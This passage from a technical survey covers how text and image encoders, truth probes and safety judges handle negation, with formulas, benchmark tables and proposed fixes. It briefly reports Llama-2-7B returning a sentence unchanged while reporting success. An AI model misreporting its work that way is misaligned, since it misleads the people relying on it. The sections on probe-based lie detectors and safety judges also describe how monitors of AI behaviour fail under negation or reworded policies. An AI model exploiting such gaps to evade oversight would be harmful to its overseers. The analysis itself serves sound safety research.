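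Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that a language model's activations separate true from false statements along two directions. One is a general truth direction g, which works for every statement. The other, k, also separates true from false, but its sign flips when the statement contains a negation. In simplified form, a statement's activation relative to the average is

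h = τg + τpk

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, so it learns their sum, w = g + k. If g and k are at right angles, its score is

w · h = τ(‖g‖² + p‖k‖²)

For affirmative statements, the two terms add up and the score has the right sign. For negated statements, the second term is subtracted, so if k is longer than g, the probe classifies true statements as false and false ones as true. A lie detector of this kind would accept "the alarm is not switched off" when it was a lie and flag it when it was true.

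In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) observed this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of the model's 32, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUC of about 0% on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction became the stronger of the two, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

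One repair is to include negated statements in the training data. In the simplified model, affirmative statements give the direction g + k and negated ones give g − k, so their average is g. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that training on statements together with their opposites improved results on other negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues' method, TTPD, models polarity separately. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), TTPD first fits one direction that predicts whether a statement is true and another that predicts whether it contains a negation. It then trains a small classifier on each activation's values along these two directions. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD correctly classified 94% of simple statements. It also detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic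 regression.

The two-direction picture does not hold throughout a model. Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, layer 12 in the model that Poulis and colleagues used. The balance between the directions shifts from layer to layer, so Poulis and colleagues regard the picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how it represents truth. An operator could therefore avoid much of the problem by reading a later layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

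All these tests use short factual statements, but a monitor for a deployed chatbot has to judge conversational answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a linear truth probe trained on affirmative and negated statements. Those statements had none of the formatting that marks turns in a chat, and the probe can perform poorly in chat settings. Training on negated examples helps a probe handle negation, but not other differences between its training data and real use.

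## Remedies that change the encoder

Truth probes handled negation better once their training data included negated statements. Researchers have tried the same remedy on embedding models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Other remedies keep the model's weights fixed and change how a system uses its vectors.

### Making captions with negations

Captions with relevant negations are scarce, so researchers generate them with language models. The methods differ in whether the negated caption is true of the image.

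Singh and colleagues trained ConCLIP on CC-Neg, where each negated caption denies something visible in the image. These false captions serve as hard negatives, so training lowers their similarity to the image.

For NegationCLIP, Park and colleagues generated true captions containing negation. They gave a language model only the caption of a COCO photograph and had it name an object likely to appear in such a scene. A multimodal model then checked the photograph, and if the object was missing, the language model added its absence to the caption. This produced 147,000 image-caption pairs. Another 82,000 came from questions about images where the answer was "no", so the captions also negate actions and attributes. When the researchers used only captions about missing objects, choosing plausible objects instead of random ones raised accuracy on VALSE from 73.8% to 80.2%.

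Alhamoud and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with about 10 million captioned images. They also had a language model propose plausible objects, and used an object detector to confirm that these were missing. They built two training sets. NegCap has three true captions with negations per image, and NegMCQ has one true caption and three false ones. On NegCap they used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss. On NegMCQ they used a multiple-choice loss. If s₁ to s₄ are an image's similarities to its four captions and s_c is the similarity to the true one, the loss is

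−log [ exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ]

Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, compared training on false negated captions with training on true ones. ConCLIP, trained to reject false captions, scored 99.7% on CC-Neg but only 55.2% on NegRefCOCOg, where the original CLIP scored 57.7%. NegationCLIP, trained on true captions, reached 63.9% on NegRefCOCOg but only 66.2% on CC-Neg, about the same as the original CLIP. Xu's own model, Omni-NegCLIP, is trained to push false negated captions away from the image and pull true ones towards it, while keeping the true negated caption distinct from the original caption. Training changes only the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers and the final projection, because early layers learned negation better than late ones when Xu trained them one at a time.

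Omni-NegCLIP scored 99.6% on CC-Neg and 64.5% on NegRefCOCOg, where it got only three more of the 440 phrases right than NegationCLIP. The CC-Neg score is also less impressive than it looks, because the negated caption in that benchmark is always false.

### Gains and losses in ordinary retrieval

Fine-tuning can improve a model for reasons unrelated to negation. To check for this, Alhamoud and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions of the same images. The table gives recall@5 for the two retrieval tasks on COCO, and accuracy for the multiple-choice questions.

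| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with negations | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| NegCap | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| NegCap and NegMCQ | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

NegCap raised recall on negated queries by 9.8 points, but the original captions alone raised it by 6.5, so only about a third of the gain comes from the negations. The multiple-choice result is clearer because the original captions lowered that score and the negated ones raised it.

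Adding NegMCQ improved the multiple-choice score further but lowered ordinary recall by more than four points compared with NegCap alone. The size of this drop depends on the starting model. With the same combined data, NegCLIP gained 27.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, and its ordinary recall stayed at about 69%.

Other fine-tuned models seem to get better at ordinary retrieval. NegationCLIP's recall on COCO rose from 54.8% to 68.0%, but much of this gain probably comes from its training data, which Park and colleagues built from COCO photographs and captions. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell slightly, from 62.0% to 61.0%.

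Studies disagree on whether ConCLIP is more or less accurate than the original CLIP on ImageNet. Park and colleagues report that its accuracy was 1.1 points higher, while Xiao and colleagues report that it was 2.9 points lower. Their figures for the original CLIP also differ by eight points, so they probably ran the test differently.

### Choosing a caption and ranking images

The results conflict most over whether fine-tuned models have learned negation. Alshehri and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test and found almost the same improvement as Alhamoud and colleagues, from 39.3% to 54.5%. But they also ran a polarity test, which measures how often a photograph without X scores above a photograph with X for the query "no X". The five fine-tuned models they tested got between 9.3% and 19.0% of these pairs right, where chance is 50%, so they usually gave the higher score to the photograph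 with X.

Both results can be true because the tests make different comparisons. The multiple-choice test compares several captions for one image, while the polarity test compares several images for one caption. The table shows invented similarity scores for a model that does perfectly on one test and fails completely on the other.

| Caption | Photograph without a dog | Photograph with a dog |
|---|---|---|
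| "A dog" | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "No dog" | 0.22 | 0.27 |

When this model chooses a caption, it compares the scores within a column. It correctly chooses "no dog" for the photograph without a dog and "a dog" for the other. But when it ranks photographs for "no dog", it compares the scores within the bottom row and ranks the photograph with the dog first.

More generally, let x be 1 if a photograph shows a dog and 0 otherwise, and write the two scores as

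s("a dog") = a + bx

s("no dog") = c + dx

The model chooses the right caption for both photographs if a < c and c + d < a + b. It ranks the photographs correctly for "no dog" only if d is negative. In the example, d is 0.05, so a dog raises the score of "no dog". The model still chooses the right captions because a dog raises the score of "a dog" more, but it fails the polarity test, which requires a dog to lower the score of "no dog".

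Alshehri and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Their FACTOR-Bench, a test of words such as "not", "and" and "or", includes questions with one image and two captions, such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle". The table compares accuracy on these questions with accuracy on the other tests. NegFull means fine-tuning on NegCap and NegMCQ together.

| Model | Two captions, one image (chance 50%) | NegBench multiple choice (chance 25%) | Images ranked for "no X" (chance 50%) | Ordinary retrieval, recall@5 |
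|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.0% | 39.3% | 11.2% | 55.3% |
| NegCLIP | 66.0% | 28.7% | 9.3% | 69.3% |
| ConCLIP | 67.7% | 25.7% | 17.2% | 52.3% |
| NegationCLIP | 76.3% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 68.6% |
| CLIP with NegFull | 73.7% | 54.5% | 12.7% | 54.7% |
| NegCLIP with NegFull | 77.3% | 56.2% | 10.9% | 69.6% |

NegationCLIP chose correctly between two captions in 76.3% of cases but ranked only 19.0% of image pairs correctly. Fine-tuning on NegFull raised CLIP's two-caption score by almost 16 points but its ranking score by only 1.5.

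The multiple-choice loss helps explain this pattern. Adding the same amount to an image's similarity with all four captions leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly train the model to lower the score of "no dog" when a dog appears. CLIP's ordinary loss does compare different images against the same caption, but a training batch rarely contains two images that differ only in the negated object.

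Part of the multiple-choice gain may come from familiarity with NegBench's format. The three fine-tuned models that didn't train on NegBench data scored below the original CLIP on the multiple-choice questions. The gain on FACTOR-Bench suggests that the NegFull models learned something more general. But fine-tuning on NegFull also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% to 19.3% on questions where "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.

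The relevant test for a safety system depends on how it makes decisions. A monitor that compares each frame with "a worker wearing a helmet" and "a worker without a helmet", then picks the closer caption, could benefit from this kind of fine-tuning. An inspector searching for "construction sites with no barriers" and an alarm with a fixed threshold for one negated caption both need the model to rank images correctly. In the invented example, any threshold low enough for the photograph without a dog to match "no dog" also lets the photograph with a dog match.

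One objection to the polarity test is that its queries are unusually short. The fine-tuned models learned from captions that also describe what the image shows, and people often search that way too. Sammani and colleagues tested these more descriptive queries in SimpleNeg. Their largest judge accepted 53.1% of the top images from a CLIP model fine-tuned on NegBench data and 44.9% of those from the original. The improvement was small on NegBench's longer queries. When the top image showed the right scene, it also satisfied the negation in 88% of cases for the fine-tuned model (43.8 divided by 49.9) and 85% for the original.

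NegRefCOCOg also compares images for one phrase, and NegationCLIP does better than chance on it. But a phrase like "a man with a beard not riding an elephant" includes an affirmative detail, the beard, that can identify the right part of the picture. The polarity test removes such clues, so it is less like a typical search but better tests whether "no" reverses the effect of naming the object.

### Re-weighting a text embedding

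Cao improved text models without training them further. The method gives more weight to dimensions that help separate a negation from a paraphrase. For a sentence with the vector T, its paraphrase P and its negation N, dimension k contributes

v_k = T_k P_k / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − T_k N_k / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

to the difference between cos(T, P) and cos(T, N). Cao averages v_k over many such triplets and divides the averages by the largest one. If the result is v̄_k, the weight of dimension k is

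w_k = exp(a v̄_k) / Σ_j exp(a v̄_j)

Here a controls how strongly the weights differ, and a = 0 makes them all equal. A system multiplies each vector by these weights, element by element, before computing the cosine similarity.

A toy example with three dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the dimensions stand for topic, wording and polarity, and a = 1.

| | Topic | Wording | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
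| Sentence T | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Paraphrase P | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Negation N | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution v | 0.12 | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| Weight w | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Before re-weighting, the sentence has a similarity of 0.85 to its paraphrase and 0.86 to its negation. Afterwards, these are 0.999 and 0.69. The method gives polarity more weight, but it also removes nearly all the influence of wording, which had made the negation look close.

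Real dimensions don't separate topic and polarity neatly. The weights can only stretch or shrink existing dimensions, so the method works less well when the same dimensions carry both.

On the eight main models, re-weighting raised the share of cases where the paraphrase scored above the simple negation from 77.3% to 81.9%, so the negation still scored higher in almost one case in five. On the harder SemAntoNeg benchmark, the weights learned from simple negations raised average accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. When Cao learned the weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples instead, accuracy on the remaining data rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. Using 1,000 examples added only 1.4 points. A small set of examples therefore helps a lot if it contains the kind of negation the system will encounter.

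Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters. Re-weighting slightly lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings, which mainly track topic, from 0.866 to 0.857, so a system that sorts reports by subject should keep the original vectors. A company could store one set of vectors and apply the weights only when it checks a report against a rule, without affecting its search engine.

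### Fine-tuning text encoders

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* presents a training set that covers more kinds of negation than adding "not". It takes sentences from existing collections and uses GPT-3.5 to negate each one in four ways: with "not" on the verb, with words like "no" or "never", with a prefix or suffix, and with an antonym or a word of negative meaning. GPT-3.5 also writes two hedged versions of each sentence, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". Filtering leaves 31,000 original sentences, which give 248,000 triplets of an original, a hedged version and a negated version. Training pulls each original towards its hedged version and pushes it away from its negated one.

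The researchers fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, which Anschütz and colleagues had also fine-tuned. The table compares the original model with both fine-tuned versions. The last column is the average score on MTEB's search tasks.

| Version | NevIR (chance 25%) | ExcluIR (chance 50%) | Search tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1% | 69.3% | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned by Anschütz and colleagues | 18.1% | 46.8% | 36.1 |
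| Fine-tuned on varied negations and hedges | 40.6% | 73.1% | 35.8 |

The 40.6% on NevIR is slightly higher than the best result for a bi-encoder in van den Elsen and colleagues' comparison, although this model is small. Both fine-tuned versions lost about the same amount on search, so variety seems to have produced a larger gain without making search worse. Fine-tuning on NevIR itself raises scores on that benchmark but also lowers them on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches.

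The new model can still give a high similarity to a sentence containing "no" when the meaning matches. For "Global warming is real", the original model gave a higher similarity to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.39 for the "hoax" sentence and 0.85 for the "no doubt" sentence.

The hedged sentences helped limit the damage to search. On a smaller selection of MTEB tasks, the search score fell from 48.5 to 34.6 after training with them and to 30.9 after training without them. But they could create a problem for safety rules, because they teach the model to treat a statement and its weakened version as similar, and the hedging words include "should" and "may". Frias found that one deployed encoder already missed the change from "must" to "should". Fine-tuning on hedges could make this error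 worse, though the study doesn't test it on instructions.

Negation can also be affixal, meaning that it uses a prefix or suffix. A safety report may call a ladder "unsafe" instead of "not safe", and a model that has learned to respond to "not" won't necessarily respond to "un-". The new training set includes affixal negation, but the example given, "The non-flying plane is not in the clouds and blue sky", also contains a "not", so the model could learn to reject such a sentence without using the prefix. The results also don't separate kinds of negation, so the gain on NevIR is weak evidence that the model now distinguishes "safe" from "unsafe".

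### Adding parts to an unchanged CLIP

CLIPGlasses, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds two small networks. One, called Lens, takes the text encoder's internal states and estimates a vector for the negated content, such as "dog" in "no dog". The other, called Frame, estimates from the image and text how strongly to penalise that content. If s is the image's ordinary similarity to the text, s_neg its similarity to the negated content and λ the strength, the new score is

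S = s − λ max(s_neg, 0)

A separate classifier turns the penalty off for texts without negation.

Unlike fine-tuning, this formula subtracts λ times the similarity to the negated object. In the earlier invented example, "no dog" had a similarity of 0.27 to the photograph with a dog and 0.22 to the one without. If the similarities to "dog" alone are 0.30 and 0.20, λ = 0.8 gives scores of 0.03 and 0.06, so the photograph without a dog ranks first. With λ = 0.4, the scores are 0.15 and 0.14, and the order is still wrong. The method therefore depends on identifying the negated content and choosing a large enough λ. Xiao and colleagues don't report a polarity test.

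After training on CC-Neg, CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on that benchmark, compared with 99.7% for ConCLIP. When trained on only 5,000 images from NegBench, it scored 93.4% on CC-Neg, while ConCLIP scored 65.9%. CLIPGlasses's ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original CLIP's.

The results on NegBench's multiple-choice questions are less convincing. CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% or 35.9%, depending on its training data, both higher than ConCLIP's score but lower than the 39.3% that Alshehri and colleagues measured for the original CLIP, which Xiao and colleagues leave out of their comparison. The two studies may have scored the test differently, since Xiao and colleagues list NegCLIP at 10.2% and Alshehri and colleagues list it at 28.7%.

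CLIPGlasses is also slower than a dual encoder. Frame uses both the image and the text, so it has to run for every pair, although it is much smaller than CLIP.

Sammani and colleagues add no new network and instead steer the text encoder along the negation direction they found with a linear classifier. If h is the encoder's internal state at the last word position and w is the negation direction with length 1, they replace h with

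(1 − α) h + α ‖h‖ w

They do this at every layer, with α = 0.13. The factor ‖h‖ gives the added part the same scale as the original state. Finding the direction required no images.

When scored by the largest judge, steering raised the share of SimpleNeg queries with a correct top image from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for the CLIP model fine-tuned on NegBench data. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than steering under two smaller judges, so the two methods perform about equally well on this test. The researchers also seem to have chosen α by its accuracy on SimpleNeg itself, which may overstate how well steering would work on new queries.

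It isn't obvious why steering helps, because the classifier only learned to detect that a caption contains a negation. Adding w only to the final text vector would change each image's score by the same amount for "no dog" as for "no cat". Sammani and colleagues also change earlier layers, which may let the encoder combine the negation signal with the negated object. They didn't run the polarity test, which would show whether a dog in the image then lowers the score for "no dog".

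They did test unusual images, such as a book made of glass for the query "a book not made of paper". Steering ranked a correct image first for eight of the ten queries. The original CLIP did so for six, NegCLIP and the model fine-tuned on NegBench data for five each, and ConCLIP for none. Ten queries are too few to establish that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less reliable on unfamiliar images, but ConCLIP's failure is consistent with its earlier collapse on negated captions.

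### Moving a repaired encoder into another system

Many systems include CLIP's text encoder, so developers could in principle replace it with a fine-tuned one. Park and colleagues made this easier by training only NegationCLIP's text encoder, which keeps it compatible with the original image vectors. They put it into the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the rest. On 107 prompts with negations, such as "a dog not running", the share of images that showed the subject and left out the negated content rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. With ConCLIP's encoder, the share fell to 24.3%.

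NegationCLIP's encoder raised the share from 30.8% to 42.1% in another generator, SDXL 1.0, so more than half of the images from either generator still failed. The swap also lowered SDXL's score on TIFA, a general test of how well images match their prompts, from 0.849 to 0.802, while Stable Diffusion 1.4's score hardly changed. Park and colleagues think the drop may have come from replacing both of SDXL's text encoders. They suggest that training the generator further with the new encoder could help.

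A monitor that compares vectors directly has no generator to retrain when the encoder is replaced, but it needs a new threshold. Alshehri and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' rankings of COCO images for ordinary captions with the original CLIP's and found rank correlations of only 0.76 to 0.84. Replacing the encoder can therefore change which images raise an alarm even when the rule contains no negation.

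## Remedies that handle negation outside the similarity score

Even after fine-tuning, CLIP models usually scored a photograph with a dog higher for "no dog" than a photograph without one. Yet they are good at detecting whether a photograph contains a dog. Several groups therefore use the encoder only to estimate whether each thing is present, and apply the "not" in a separate step. This leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

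### LCSE step by step

Alshehri and colleagues' method, logic-constrained score editing (LCSE), first uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to parse the query. For "umbrella and no person", the model lists "umbrella" as wanted and "person" as unwanted, and records that "and" connects them.

The encoder then compares the image with each concept separately. If s_i is the similarity to concept i, LCSE converts it into a presence score between 0 and 1:

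p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_i − μ)))

Here μ is the similarity at which the presence score is 0.5, and β controls how quickly the score rises around that point. For CLIP, the researchers use μ = 0.22 and β = 30.

LCSE handles negation by replacing p with 1 − p for every unwanted concept. It then combines the scores into one number, p_logic. For "and", it uses the harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. For "or", it uses a mean that stays close to the highest score.

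Finally, LCSE corrects the ordinary similarity s between the image and the whole query:

s_LCSE = s + (1/β) [logit(p_logic) − logit(p_soft)]

The function logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) converts the scores back to the similarity scale. The term p_soft is the plain average of the presence scores before any negation, which is roughly how CLIP combines concepts on its own. If the query contains no "and", "or" or negation, p_logic equals p_soft and the correction is zero.

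The table works through "umbrella and no person" for two photographs, using invented similarities.

| Step | Photograph with an umbrella only | Photograph with an umbrella and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary similarity to the query | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Similarity to "umbrella" and "person" | 0.27 and 0.18 | 0.27 and 0.26 |
| Presence scores | 0.82 and 0.23 | 0.82 and 0.77 |
| Scores after negating "person" | 0.82 and 0.77 | 0.82 and 0.23 |
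| p_logic (harmonic mean) | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| p_soft (plain average) | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Correction | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| LCSE score | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The ordinary score prefers the photograph with a person, and the correction reverses the order.

For a query that only negates one concept, the formula reduces to

s_LCSE = s("no X") − 2 [s("X") − μ]

LCSE therefore subtracts twice the image's similarity to X. In the earlier invented example, this raises the "no dog" score from 0.22 to 0.26 for the photograph without a dog and lowers it from 0.27 to 0.11 for the one with a dog.

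The constant μ is the same for every image, so it can't change how images rank for "no X". Its value matters when a system compares captions or applies a threshold. When Alshehri and colleagues set μ to 0.18 instead of 0.22, accuracy in choosing between captions such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle" fell from 88.0% to 58.3%. About 50 labelled images were enough to find the right value for CLIP.

### How well LCSE works

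The table compares both encoders with and without LCSE on COCO photographs.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP with LCSE | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 with LCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR-Bench (chance 50%) | 58.3% | 85.5% | 65.0% | 90.7% |
| NegBench multiple choice (chance 25%) | 39.3% | 60.3% | 27.2% | 65.2% |
| NegBench retrieval, recall@5 | 48.0% | 50.8% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval, recall@5 | 55.3% | 55.2% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

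The best fine-tuned model on FACTOR-Bench, NegationCLIP, scored 73.2%. LCSE's advantage over fine-tuned models is smaller on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, where the best of them scored 56.2%. On negated retrieval, LCSE raised CLIP's recall by less than three points, and NegationCLIP did much better, with a recall of 65.8%. As with SigLIP 2, finding the right scene probably matters more in retrieval than handling the negation.

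LCSE was almost guaranteed to leave ordinary retrieval results stable, because 97.5% of the captions contain nothing for it to correct. That stability is still useful in practice, since fine-tuning changed how models ranked images for such captions.

Alshehri and colleagues also tried 1 − p alone on the polarity test, in which a photograph without X should score higher for "no X" than one with X. It ordered 88.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 11.2% for CLIP's ordinary score. The 88.7% is about the same as CLIP's accuracy in ranking photographs for "a X", so it mainly reflects how well CLIP detects objects, and 1 − p gets the negation wrong when detection fails.

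On FACTOR-Bench, LCSE was 90.4% accurate when CLIP detected every object in the question well (AUC above 90%), but 76.0% accurate when CLIP detected at least one object poorly (AUC below 75%). CLIP alone scored 52.0% on the second group, so LCSE still helped. In a safety monitor, however, the hazard may be the object CLIP detects poorly. The racing monitor's danger score mostly followed the general scene, and replacing p with 1 − p would not fix that.

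The main tests use only one or two objects. On 145 questions with three or four, LCSE scored 95.2%, which is higher than with fewer objects, probably because the two captions disagree about several objects and so give more clues. The researchers leave attributes, relations and counting to future work.

Parsing can also introduce errors. The main FACTOR-Bench results use correct parses supplied with the questions. With GPT-4.1-mini's own parses, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but the captions follow simple templates. If the parser misses a negation, LCSE falls back on the ordinary score, and the negation has almost no effect.

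A version that uses only p_logic, without the ordinary score, did better on FACTOR-Bench (89.4%), but its recall on NegBench retrieval fell to 34.5% because it ignores the rest of the scene. That loss matters in a search engine, but an alarm that only has to detect whether a hazard is present might work better with this simpler version. Alshehri and colleagues tested only retrieval and caption choice, not a safety component.

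### Subtracting the excluded part of a text query

*E-SENS* applies a similar idea to documents. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini extract the excluded part of each query. From a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport", it extracts "Dayton International Airport". If q is the full query, q_ex the excluded part and s the similarity to document d, the new score is

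S(d) = s(d, q) − β s(d, q_ex)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. The method rescales both sets of similarities to the same range before subtracting. The stored document vectors don't change, so an operator can use the method with a commercial embedding service.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on ExcluIR's exclusion queries. The table shows how often the wanted document and the excluded document each appeared in the top five results for two of the four embedding models.

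| Penalty weight β | text-embedding-3-small: wanted | text-embedding-3-small: excluded | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: wanted | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 87.9% | 94.2% | 73.6% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 64.5% |
| 0.2 | 93.8% | 67.5% | 94.0% | 54.1% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 54.3% | 93.8% | 43.5% |

A moderate penalty removes almost none of the wanted documents, but it leaves the excluded document in the top five for about half the queries. With β = 1, the excluded document appeared in only 3.0% to 3.6% of result lists, averaged over several list lengths, while the wanted one appeared in 77.9% to 83.5%. Removing nearly all excluded documents meant losing more than a tenth of the wanted ones.

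Some of these losses occur because a wanted document mentions the excluded item in passing, as when a film's page lists an actor the user wants to avoid. Others occur because two items are close in the embedding space, such as two adaptations of the same story. The penalty applies to whole documents, so it can't distinguish a brief mention from the main subject.

*E-SENS* reports results only for document retrieval, where users want to avoid the subject they exclude. The method could do harm in a guardrail that looks up policy clauses, because the guardrail needs the rules about that subject. If a tenant asks the landlord's chatbot, "How can I manage without a smoke alarm in my kitchen?", the method would probably treat "smoke alarm" as unwanted and rank the smoke-alarm rule lower.

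### Training-free methods for images

Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, in *Negation Matters*, combine a subtraction with SpaceVLM, the method that chooses a query vector near the wanted concept and away from the unwanted one. A language model splits "a picture with a girl but no dog" into the wanted scene, the unwanted dog, and a combined scene with both. From these and the full caption, their method builds three query vectors. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are an image's similarities to them and s_neg is its similarity to "dog", the score is

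S = 0.35 s₁ + 0.35 s₂ + 0.30 s₃ − ω max(s_neg, 0)

The weight ω is 0.45 for explicit words like "no", 0.30 for phrases like "lacks", and 0.15 for hints such as "appears absent". In a safety rule, the penalty for the same hazard would then depend on the rule's wording.

On NegBench's negated COCO queries, the method raised CLIP's recall@5 from 47.9% to 54.9%, about the same as SpaceVLM alone (55.1%). On video, it outperformed both, reaching 53.0% compared with 49.4% for SpaceVLM and 45.9% for CLIP. When Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar raised ω from zero to the values above, recall on COCO rose from 51.7% to 54.9%. Raising ω by a further third lowered recall to 54.4%, which suggests that too strong a penalty starts to remove wanted images. They don't report how many of the returned images contain the excluded object, so readers can't weigh this loss of recall against any improvement in exclusion.

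*Know-Thy-Not* measures the other side more directly. Kim and colleagues first remove the excluded concept's direction from the query vector. They then subtract a penalty, w × p_neg, that depends on the image. For a query with one wanted concept, such as "a cat without a dog", their formula reduces to

p_neg = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(s_dog − s_cat))) − 0.25

The penalty is therefore high only if the image matches "dog" about as well as "cat", or better. This corrects for images that have high similarities to everything, but it could miss small hazards. Suppose a drone's image has a similarity of 0.29 to "flat field" and 0.23 to "people" because one person is standing far away. The first term is then only 0.05, so the person hardly affects the score.

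To test their method, Kim and colleagues built COCO-Confusion, where every image shows the wanted object and some also show the excluded one, so a model can't do well just by finding the right scene. The method raised mean average precision, which is higher when the correct images rank nearer the top, from 63.2% to 82.8% for one version of CLIP, compared with 72.9% for NegationCLIP. For the largest SigLIP 2 model, removing the excluded direction from the query raised it from 61.5% to 78.6%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.1%. About a third of the total gain for that model thus came from checking the image for the excluded object.

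Ordinary recall@5 barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.2%. The parser relies on a fixed list of cues such as "no", "without" and "free of", so it may miss less common wording. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can penalise a correct result when an image scores highly for an object it doesn't contain.

Using this method in a monitor would take further work. The weight w is 1/√N, where N is the number of candidates, so it is 0.5 for four captions but about 0.014 for 5,000 images. A monitor that scores one frame at a time has no candidate set, so its designer would have to choose a weight and a threshold another way. Neither image method has been tested on a safety component.

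### Describing the forbidden state

Designers of safety systems can often avoid negation by describing the forbidden situation in positive terms. For example, the system can check for "the agent is in the lava" and raise an alarm when it finds a match. The table shows how this would work for different kinds of rules.

| Rule | What the encoder looks for | When the program raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
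| "Do not enter the lava" | The agent in the lava | When it is present |
| "Wear a helmet" | A helmet on the worker's head | When it is absent |
| "Do not disable the smoke alarm unless you are replacing it" | Disabling the alarm; replacing the alarm | When the first is present and the second is absent |
| "Only summarise documents" | A request to summarise a document | When it is absent |

The method suits images better than text because a photograph of a bare-headed worker contains no "not" for the encoder to miss. A negation-blind encoder will match the written report "the worker is not wearing a helmet" to "helmet", so for text a parser has to process the incoming message as well as the rule. In the last row, requests that merely resemble summarising will still pass.

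Rewriting rules is easier to check than parsing queries, because an operator writes each rule once and a person can review the new version before anyone relies on it. Automatic rewriting is riskier. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gives examples in which Llama-2-7B, asked to remove a negation, refused because the result would be false, or returned the sentence unchanged and reported success. ChatGPT only replaced "can't" with "cannot". These models are old, but the small rewriting model in *Tell Robot What Not to Do* also dropped exclusions.

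Rewriting a text can also remove useful context. In *E-SENS*, replacing the original query with a version that omitted the exclusion lowered recall, so Kim and colleagues kept the original and used the extracted part only for the penalty.

Some safety components already use positive descriptions, including Lou and colleagues' cost function and LORD's collision reward. Neither study compared a negated rule with an otherwise identical positive one, and the racing monitor's danger captions show that avoiding "not" isn't always enough.

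### Passing candidates to a second model

Similarity can also be a first filter, as in clause lookup. A second model then decides whether each retrieved rule applies to the text. The filter should use a low similarity threshold, because the second model can reject irrelevant rules but can't recover relevant ones that the filter has removed.

The second model can be a cross-encoder, though even the best one on NevIR got about a third of the pairs wrong. It can also be an entailment model, which reads two statements and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Because a prohibition isn't a statement, the designer would have to turn "do not enter the lava" into "the agent entered the lava" and check whether the report implies it. Entailment models can misread negation too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) notes this problem in those based on BERT, an older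 type of language model.

A check by a current language model is the most flexible option, because the model can apply a rule along with its exceptions. SMALL used such a check inside a cost function, but only with prohibitions.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then judge the behaviour safe or unsafe. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from". Three people checked that the versions were equivalent. The four judges were small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

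Switching to equivalent wording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when a model judged the same prompt again. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions out of the rules and into a section at the start. Operators who use such a judge should therefore test it on the exact layout of their policy, especially where exceptions matter.

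The judges did respond to the strength of a rule. When Weng and colleagues made a strict policy lenient, for example by changing "must not" to "should avoid", between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The encoder that Frias tested largely missed this kind of change.

A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdict no more often after an equivalent rewrite than when it judged the same prompt again. However, 31% of the changes that occurred were on clear cases under equivalent wording. These tests cover a real safety component, but they don't include a policy with reversed polarity, such as "must" in place of "must not".

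### Do language models misread prohibitions?

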